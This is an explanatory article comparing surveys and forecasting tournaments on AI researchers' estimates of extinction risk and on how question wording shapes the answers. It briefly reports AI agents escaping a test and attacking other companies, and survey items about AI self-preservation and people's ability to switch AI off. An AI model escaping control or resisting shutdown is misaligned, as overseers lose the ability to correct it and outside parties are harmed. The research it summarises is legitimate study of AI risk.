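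The question asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", without mentioning anything that would have to receive less. It defined safety research broadly, as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, and its examples included making models easier to interpret as well as studying existential risk. A respondent could want more of this research without worrying about extinction, and many had other worries. In the 2023 survey, 86 percent said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the 11 scenarios listed.

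The survey summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will do exactly what people ask for, which may not be what they want. In 2023, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Researchers seem more willing to acknowledge the risk than to prioritise it, even within their own field.

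### Why did the median stay at 5 percent?

Researchers came to expect HLMI 13 years sooner, and wanted more safety research than they had in 2016, but oddly did not become more worried about the outcome. The timing explains a little of this. Support for safety research grew between 2016 and 2019, when the expected arrival of HLMI barely moved. The 13-year change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when support was nearly flat. These look like two separate changes of opinion, and only the second is recent enough to have much to do with ChatGPT.

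Part of the puzzle comes from how the questions are worded. The outcome question asks people to assume that HLMI will exist and to judge its long-run effects, so someone who moves its arrival from 2060 to 2047 need not change their answer. The general extinction question has no deadline either. An earlier date should raise the estimate only for people who think that a faster arrival leaves too little time to make the technology safe, or who had doubted that it would arrive at all. A third version of the question, about extinction within the next 100 years, would be more sensitive to dates, but AI Impacts first asked it in 2023, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

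Researchers' other views about what follows HLMI were just as steady. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave about even odds that a well-known argument for an "intelligence explosion" was broadly correct. According to this argument, AI systems that do nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median estimate of the chance of explosive progress within two years of HLMI was 20 percent in each survey. Researchers may have changed their minds about when HLMI would arrive without changing their views of its effects.

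#### Round numbers

People who estimate a small probability tend to write 1%, 5% or 10%, and very few write 7%. The median therefore moves in jumps and can stay at 5% while opinion shifts, as happened between 2022 and 2023.

The median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 5 percent chance in both 2022 and 2023, even though the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent. In 2022, 48 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. If another three in every hundred had done so, the median would have been 10 percent, twice the 2016 figure. By 2023, the share had fallen to 38 percent. Another 20 percent gave answers from 5 to just under 10 percent, most of them presumably exactly 5, and the remaining 42 percent gave less than 5, so the median stayed at 5 percent.

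A small difference in answers can also produce a large difference in medians between questions. One version of the 2023 extinction question asked specifically about people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10 percent, twice that of the general version. Yet the share of people answering 10 percent or more was only four percentage points higher, at 51 percent compared with 47 percent.

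Rounding can keep the median still even when opinion shifts, but the means for the two questions moved in opposite directions. The mean for an extremely bad outcome fell by five points, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment rose from 15.7 to 16.2 percent. That rise is weak evidence because only 149 people answered the extinction question in 2022 and answers varied widely. The margin of error on the change is nearly four points, so the true change could have been anything from a fall of three points to a rise of four.

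The fall on the outcome question is based on more answers, 559 in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, but differences in dropout may have exaggerated it. More than a quarter of the people who began the 2022 survey did not finish it, compared with 5 percent in 2023. If those who quit were less worried than those who finished, the 2022 figures were too high and the real fall was smaller.

#### A different sample

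The 2023 survey added four venues to the original two, NeurIPS and ICML, but less worried newcomers do not appear to have masked rising concern among researchers from the original two. About 58 percent of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and Grace and colleagues found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. The median also does not depend on people who study the subject. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent on the extinction questions.

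The comparison with 2016 is harder to defend because the field has changed so much. According to the preprint, the typical respondent in 2023 had worked in their main area of AI for only five years, and so had started after the 2016 survey. Some researchers who answered in 2016 may have become far more worried since, as Hinton and Bengio did, but the surveys would show no change if younger colleagues with milder views took their place in the sample.

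#### Updates that cancel out

The answers show no sign that the events of 2022 and 2023 made worried researchers more worried and calm ones calmer, which would have spread the answers out. On the general extinction question, the middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points in both years, almost certainly from 1 to 20 percent, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, went from 22 points to 23. On the outcome question, the average probabilities of very good and very bad outcomes both fell slightly.

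But the spread would also have stayed the same if some sceptics had become worried and an equal number of worried researchers had relaxed. Opposing changes could even cancel out within one person, who might be alarmed by how fast AI was advancing but reassured that chatbots mostly did as they were told. The surveys cannot detect either pattern because they drew a new sample each time. AI Impacts would have to put the question to the same people again and ask those whose answers had changed why.

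Of these explanations, rounding and the wording of the questions have the best support. Opinion could have shifted a fair amount while the median stayed at 5 percent, and estimates on the outcome question probably fell between 2022 and 2023. But the unchanged median makes it unlikely that concern among AI researchers rose greatly during ChatGPT's first year, when several of the field's most famous members were announcing that they had become afraid.

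### Nothing comparable since 2023

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Its *FAQ*, written around the time the 2023 paper appeared in a journal in October 2025, said the results were "coming soon". They were still not out in March 2026, when the creator of a question on a prediction market, Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), extended its deadline to wait for them. No published results appear to have replaced those of 2023. When Kauk put the extinction question to 241 language models in November 2026, the human answers used for comparison were three years old. (The models' median was 10 percent, but Kauk thinks they were probably echoing what people had written, including published surveys of experts, so they are no substitute for asking researchers.)

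Other surveys have asked different questions. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, which does not produce a probability (*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation). In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

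That result contrasts with the 2023 ESPAI, which asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 35 percent chose a slower rate, while 38 percent chose a faster one. Opinion may well have shifted, as the public statements of 2026 also suggest. But the questions differ, and the respondents may too. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent could still want to slow down because of lost jobs or concentrated power.

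The 5 percent median that newspapers still quote is from October 2023, and no published survey yet shows what probability AI researchers as a group give to catastrophe in late 2026. Everyone in the table answered before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked other companies, and before Anthropic's models were writing most of its code. Those events may have raised researchers' estimates, but they may also have lowered some, since the attacks did little damage and the companies responded.

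## How much do the answers depend on how the question is asked?

The wording of a question can change AI researchers' forecasts of dates by decades, but has changed their estimates of extinction risk much less. There is a bigger contrast between asking researchers how likely a catastrophe is and asking what worries them most. In ESPAI's October 2023 survey, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 percent. The following summer, a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, and only 3 percent named existential risk, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The two results are compatible, because the same person could see a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry more about something else.

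### Dates

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. ESPAI tests for such effects by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. To forecast HLMI, half of the 2023 respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent). The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's forecasts reached a 50 percent chance after 17 years, and the second group's after 34. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight to get the much-quoted date of 2047.

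The gap was far larger when the question was about occupations instead of tasks. The forecast for "full automation of labor," the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2116. That is 69 years later than the forecast for HLMI, though the two events sound nearly the same.

Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap, though they suggest several possible causes. The people asked about full automation first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and tried to think of a job that machines would take over last. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Some respondents may also have pictured employers replacing their workers, despite the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". That mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting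 and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by staff, also describes full automation as requiring economic deployment.

### The probability of extinction

In 2023, ESPAI used four wordings to ask about the worst outcomes. The median answer was 10 percent for the wording that mentioned people's inability to control AI and 5 percent for the other three. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version, but they were assigned at random, and the means (19.4 and 16.2 percent) differ by more than chance would easily explain. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

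That result bears on a common complaint about the survey, that its questions were too vague. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying a mechanism. He is right that they were vague, but a more specific question might have produced higher numbers.

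The outcome respondents are asked about is also vague. Even the most careful wording combines human extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so it is unclear how much of the 5 percent is for extinction alone. Grace, writing for AI Impacts, sees some evidence that this share is low, because some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster. Headlines in January 2024 that said AI had a 5 percent chance of wiping out humanity therefore overstated the respondents' answers.

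All four wordings asked for a plain probability, which may have raised the answers. In a 2023 study, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI. Some of them first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the others'. If AI researchers responded similarly, an estimate of 5 percent would become about 1 in 20 million.

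Grace doubts that it would. A researcher who believed the risk was tiny and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. If thinking more about rare events lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about advanced AI should give the lowest numbers, but their median on the extinction questions was 9 percent. These are good reasons to think that researchers who answer 5 percent don't just mean "almost zero". They are weaker evidence that researchers would stick to 5 percent after seeing the lightning example. AI Impacts could test that by showing the example to a random half of its next sample.

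### Who answers, and who asks

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and would rather see money go to research that assesses each risk and benefit.

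The assumption that HLMI will exist matters less than it seems. It does raise the answers of people who doubt that HLMI will arrive. Someone who gives HLMI a 50 percent chance of ever existing, and a 5 percent chance of causing disaster if it does, sees an overall risk of only 2.5 percent. But the extinction questions ask about "future AI advances" without assuming HLMI, and the general version also had a median of 5 percent.

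Dietterich's doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer, and Grace partly accepts it. Her team warns in its paper that the respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors. A catastrophe would depend partly on laws, wars and markets, which a specialist in computer vision has no special reason to understand. Grace still thinks the guesses disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and that they can inform policy, which rests on somebody's guesses about the future anyway. Disproving the claim requires only that researchers report their views honestly, but informing policy requires their guesses to be better than a policymaker's own, which the survey cannot show.

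Some researchers also suspect that AI Impacts' funding influenced its questions. Scientific American reports that the group has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and ranks AI among the main threats to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, said that some people in AI think the focus on existential risk comes at the expense of other issues. Grace replied that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think, and that she has written one of the best pieces on the case against extinction. She also said that funding for this work is easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which reduces bias. Funding could still have subtly influenced which questions seemed worth asking, but the wordings are public, so critics can judge them directly.

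If many other sceptics declined to take part, as Dietterich did, the results would suffer from non-response bias, because the people who answered would differ from those who did not. Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part. To keep opinions from affecting who responded, AI Impacts described the topic in its invitation as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of those who began the survey, 95 percent finished it. Even if those who dropped out had been the least worried, the median would still have been 5 percent.

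Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted, women 66 percent, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69 percent. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation, suspected that the survey mostly reached junior people with less email, and the last figure fits that guess. But these differences seem to have had little effect on the estimates of risk. Academics and people in industry gave the same median estimate, and women, who expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, were only about a tenth of the field.

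Such checks can compare people's jobs and citations, but not the opinions of people who never answered. About 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. By a rough calculation, if fewer than 49 percent of nonrespondents would have said the same, the median for both groups together would be below 5 percent. A nine-point difference between respondents and nonrespondents is quite possible. The claim that many researchers see a real risk is much safer, because it rests on the more than 1,500 respondents who gave 5 percent or more and doesn't depend on what anyone else thinks.

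### What researchers say without a prompt

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL objected to asking for probabilities at all. They argued that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, which hides the researchers' uncertainty and excludes other ideas of what the risks are. They wanted researchers to describe their concerns in their own words.

The survey team drew its sample from researchers with papers posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024 in four fields: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language. From 165,226 researchers, the team picked 99,516 at random, sent each an invitation and two reminders, and offered no payment. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. People started 7,595 surveys, which gives the published response rate of 7.6 percent, and completed 5,318. The team analysed 4,260, or 4.3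 percent of those invited. Respondents worked in 92 countries, and 77 percent were at universities or research organisations.

When asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87 percent of respondents said that the benefits were greater or that the two balanced, and 9 percent said that the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57 and 28 percent.

In the survey, 3,718 people wrote an answer to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team tried sorting the answers with software but found the results unhelpful, so it sorted them by hand. One researcher sorted the first tenth into 65 categories, which the team refined to 51. Each answer could go in up to three categories. These are the most common categories, along with those closest to catastrophe.

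| Code | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional harm by members of the public or criminals |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | Fewer jobs for people |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI fits human values and stays under control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
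| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People losing agency or meaning to automation |

No single worry dominated, and existential risk ranked below hype (5.1 percent) and people's poor understanding of AI (5.4 percent). About half of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of these, 5 percent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed.

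AI Impacts and the UCL team have a low opinion of each other's methods. Grace notes that UCL's response rate was less than a third of ESPAI's, and that the team reported no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. Like AI Impacts, they have a point of view, and they present their result as a "corrective" to the attention AI safety researchers give to speculative risks.

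### How 5 percent and 3 percent fit together

Suppose that 100 researchers answer both questions as follows.

| Number of researchers | Probability each gives to extinction | Greatest worry each names |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | Extinction |
| 52 | 5% | Misinformation, misuse, jobs and so on |
| 45 | 0% or 1% | Misinformation, misuse, jobs and so on |

When the 100 answers are listed in order, the 50th and 51st are both 5 percent, so the median is 5 percent. Only 3 of the 100 researchers name extinction as their greatest worry. One newspaper could accurately report that the typical researcher sees a 5 percent chance of extinction, and another could accurately report that 97 percent worry more about something else.

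The two numbers can also change independently. If the 52 people in the middle row changed their estimates to 20 percent, or to 1 percent, but kept the same greatest worries, the median would move to the new estimate and the share naming extinction would stay at 3 percent. The median measures acceptance, the probability that people give a risk when asked about it. The share measures salience and rank together, since people name a risk only if it comes to mind without a prompt and worries them more than any other.

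ESPAI found a similar pattern within a single survey. False information was the top concern, even though the median respondent gave extinction a 5 percent chance.

ESPAI's questions mention extinction, so its figures cannot show whether respondents would otherwise have thought of it, or where they would rank it among their concerns. The UCL survey let respondents choose only one greatest worry, so its results do not distinguish a researcher who would rank extinction a close second from one who thinks the idea absurd.

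The results also depend on how answers are coded. ESPAI's extinction questions include permanent disempowerment, whereas the UCL team gave disempowerment its own code. The team's example is an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI becomes more capable, which ESPAI would probably have counted as an existential catastrophe. The five codes at the bottom of the table add up to 12 percent of answers, but one answer could receive several codes, and not all of these answers concern catastrophe, so the true share of people with such worries could be as low as 4 percent.

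Some worries about catastrophe may also have been coded as malicious use, which would include an engineered virus. In ESPAI, 73 percent of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern. But the UCL team's example of malicious use comes from someone who said they did not fear a rogue superintelligence. Ananya Karanam of the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, who did most of the coding, writes that few people described the misuse they had in mind. She acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the codes, and the paper does not report how often a second coder agreed with hers.

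### Three other surveys

The UCL question about balance also doesn't show how large people think the risks are. Someone who expects enormous benefits and enormous risks can say that they balance, and so can someone who expects little of either. In a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Risk Research*, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard distinguished between these views. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists in the United States, with a response rate of 8 percent, and grouped them by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9 percent, was ambivalent, seeing high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2 percent of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 20.6 percent of the scientists were positive, 9.5 percent sceptical and 0.2 percent indifferent. Many scientists who say that benefits and risks balance may therefore see a great deal of both. The risks in this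 survey were things like inequality, lost jobs and threats to liberty, so a scientist could see high risks without thinking AI could cause extinction.

The AAAI surveyed its own community for a report on the future of AI research. Of the respondents, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77 percent prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. The Decoder reported the survey under the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The survey is shaky support for a claim about most AI researchers, because it had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students, according to AAAI (2025). The question was also about the methods of 2024–2025, so a respondent could doubt that those methods would lead to AGI and still expect AGI soon by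 another route, or fear it greatly.

The Pew Research Center surveyed a wider range of experts, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024, including some on business, policy and ethics. This partly addresses another of Mitchell's complaints about ESPAI, that it leaves out the leading conferences on AI ethics. All 1,013 experts lived in the United States, and Pew says their answers represent only the people who responded. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues report that 76 percent of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally and 15 percent expected harm, compared with 24 and 43 percent of the public. People who make their living from AI have good reason to expect a personal benefit, even if they think it carries a small chance of disaster. Despite their different expectations, experts and the public both wanted more regulation.

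### Does talk of extinction misrepresent the field?

O'Donovan and colleagues think a few prominent people have made extinction the main subject of public debate, while most researchers worry about how people will use AI. The evidence supports this well as a claim about what researchers focus on, since more ordinary harms came first in responses to both the open question and ESPAI's list of scenarios. Researchers seldom bring up extinction, despite its prominence in open letters.

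But the team also concludes that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. That is doubtful, because 51 percent of the same respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24 percent disagreed. Someone can expect AGI and still worry more about fraud this year. The survey didn't define AGI, though, so some respondents may have had something modest in mind.

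The opposing reading is that failing to mention a risk unprompted does not show that someone thinks it is small. Homeowners asked for their greatest worry about their house might mention the mortgage or a leaking roof. Few would say fire, though many insure against it. Researchers may likewise name problems they can already see while believing that extinction is possible and worth spending money to prevent. ESPAI found that most respondents want society to give AI safety research more priority, which fits this reading, although the survey's definition of safety research covers much more than extinction.

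The weakness in this defence is that a 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than almost anyone expects from misinformation. If researchers fully meant their 5 percent and ranked their worries by expected harm, many more of them should have named extinction. Perhaps they do not rank worries that way, as few people do. Or perhaps many gave 5 percent just to answer the survey question and did not think about it again. Only about one in ten ESPAI respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of machines smarter than people.

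## Why do experts disagree, and what changes their minds?

Few AI researchers have thought hard about catastrophic risk, and those who have mostly still disagree. In 2023, eleven worried forecasters and eleven sceptical ones spent eight weeks on the question. By the end, the typical worried forecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12 percent. Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well. They seem to disagree more about how quickly the world changes and how far to trust a long chain of reasoning than about particular claims about AI.

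### Tool or agent?

In early 2022 Vael Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk to about 100 AI researchers in interviews and asked what they thought. Severin Field transcribed 42 of these interviews, used a language model to extract the main objections, and turned the nine most common into statements for a survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied (about 10 percent). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

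Field found two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that people can always switch it off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect it to develop a drive for self-preservation, and to think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The last three columns of the table give average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

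| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
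| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The clusters overlap. Seventy-seven percent of respondents want researchers to be concerned, and 43 percent call the risks overstated. These figures add up to 120 percent, so at least roughly a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since someone can think that newspapers exaggerate the danger and still want the people who build the technology to think about it.

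Field also asked how well respondents knew certain AI safety terms. One was "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's argument about self-protection and resources, which 63 percent had never heard of or knew only by name. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15 percent thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

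Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But worried people also have more reason to read it, and familiarity and worry may both come from people's social circles. Someone who joins a group of safety researchers picks up the vocabulary and the concern together. The sample included no more than about ten safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the fellowship that funded the survey. Their answers were so far from everyone else's that they could have produced much of the correlation between familiarity and worry. A sceptic could also argue that some worry comes from not knowing ordinary machine learning, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about it.

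Field included a small experiment, which can help separate cause from effect. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, one each by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about the misuse of AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Their answers moved slightly toward concern, but too little to rule out chance, and the warnings shifted answers no more than the *WIRED* article did.

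Field takes this as a sign of settled worldviews, but the experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Reading for less than five minutes also teaches people very little about a research field, so the experiment was a poor test of whether familiarity leads to concern. The choice of passages may have mattered too. Gates had found that machine learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine learning researchers, and Field's respondents rated Russell's passage the most convincing of the four.

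### Months of debate

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people much longer and offered them money to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general.

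Participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages and wrote down their reasons. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so the institute asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded the most accurate. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
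|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts thought human extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The teams argued mainly over whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then, and whether it could practically kill everyone. Sceptics argued that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach the millions of people who live in very remote places. Others answered that there were many possible methods, from engineered diseases to attacks on supply chains, and that an AI might need to succeed only once.

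Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, because their views should then have converged as they shared what they knew. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because they had no reason to fear embarrassment over a forecast for 2100. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

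That evidence concerns only the worried side, although the superforecasters changed their minds just as little. The superforecasters were better overall at predicting other people's forecasts, and in both groups the people who were better at this gave lower estimates of risk. But Hadshar explains that the superforecasters were better only at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

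The format may also have been a poor way to persuade anyone. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week. Another doubted that written comment threads were adequate and had wanted to set up calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, so the "expert" estimates may partly reflect that movement's views.

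Although they disagreed about the probability, both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only after the tournament, when they divided $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. Hadshar's explanation is that they thought AI risk was underfunded for its size. Evidently, someone who puts extinction at 0.38 percent can still rank AI first for additional funding, at least among catastrophic risks.

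### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute followed the tournament with a smaller project in April and May 2023 to find out exactly where people disagreed. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. People in effective altruism and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had suggested the worried experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the worried group 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants said that the arguments they had heard were not why they changed their estimates.

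The two sides agreed on more than one might expect from their estimates. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group a 40 percent chance, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, for example through a major fall in population or very low well-being. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

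Those dates reflected different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The worried group started from the extinction of other large mammals when humans arrived on their continents, and was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

One reader of the results suggested that worried people rely on theory because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why the future will differ from the past. Another agreed that this was probably the reason, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, so a failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against the argument. The fact that worried people need a theory also gives a sceptic no reason to trust it.

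Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two sides. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1 to 2 percent if testers found such capabilities, and a worried forecaster would lower theirs from 25 to 20 percent if they did not. Either way, their estimates would still be about 20 points apart.

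The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would affect them more than theory. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is at least the sort of event they had in mind, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

### Who has been right so far?

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Superforecasters and experts had been almost equally accurate on them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but as individuals they failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. For example, both groups expected new climate technology to be deployed faster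 than it was.

On AI, expecting little change was a mistake. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more.

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
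| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the experts had given these outcomes two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters had. This is a reason to prefer the experts on how fast AI will improve, although there were only four questions, and progress on one test tends to go with progress on the others. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the sceptics of 2023 already expected very capable AI this century but doubted that it would kill everyone. The institute also found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the long-term risks.

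### The same people, asked again

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute launched in June 2025, questions the same people repeatedly, unlike the AI Impacts surveys. The launch paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, people in the technology industry and the general public. The panel began with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and is due to run for three years. Participants write down their reasons, and most questions have answers that can eventually be checked.

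In the early results, profession explained little of the disagreement. Computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry gave similar forecasts as groups, and most of the disagreement was between people in the same line of work. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of groups and found a statistically significant difference in 32, or about 8 percent, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent.

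The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in the first wave of a survey and again in the eighth, nine months later (20 April to 11 May 2026). Both times, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8 (of the century), agriculture at 9 (of the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which brought the two groups closer together.

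Although the average changes were small, individuals moved in both directions. Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11 percent lowered it by more than one level, and 74 percent stayed within one level of their first answer. Opposing changes can largely cancel out in an average, which may also have happened in the AI Impacts surveys.

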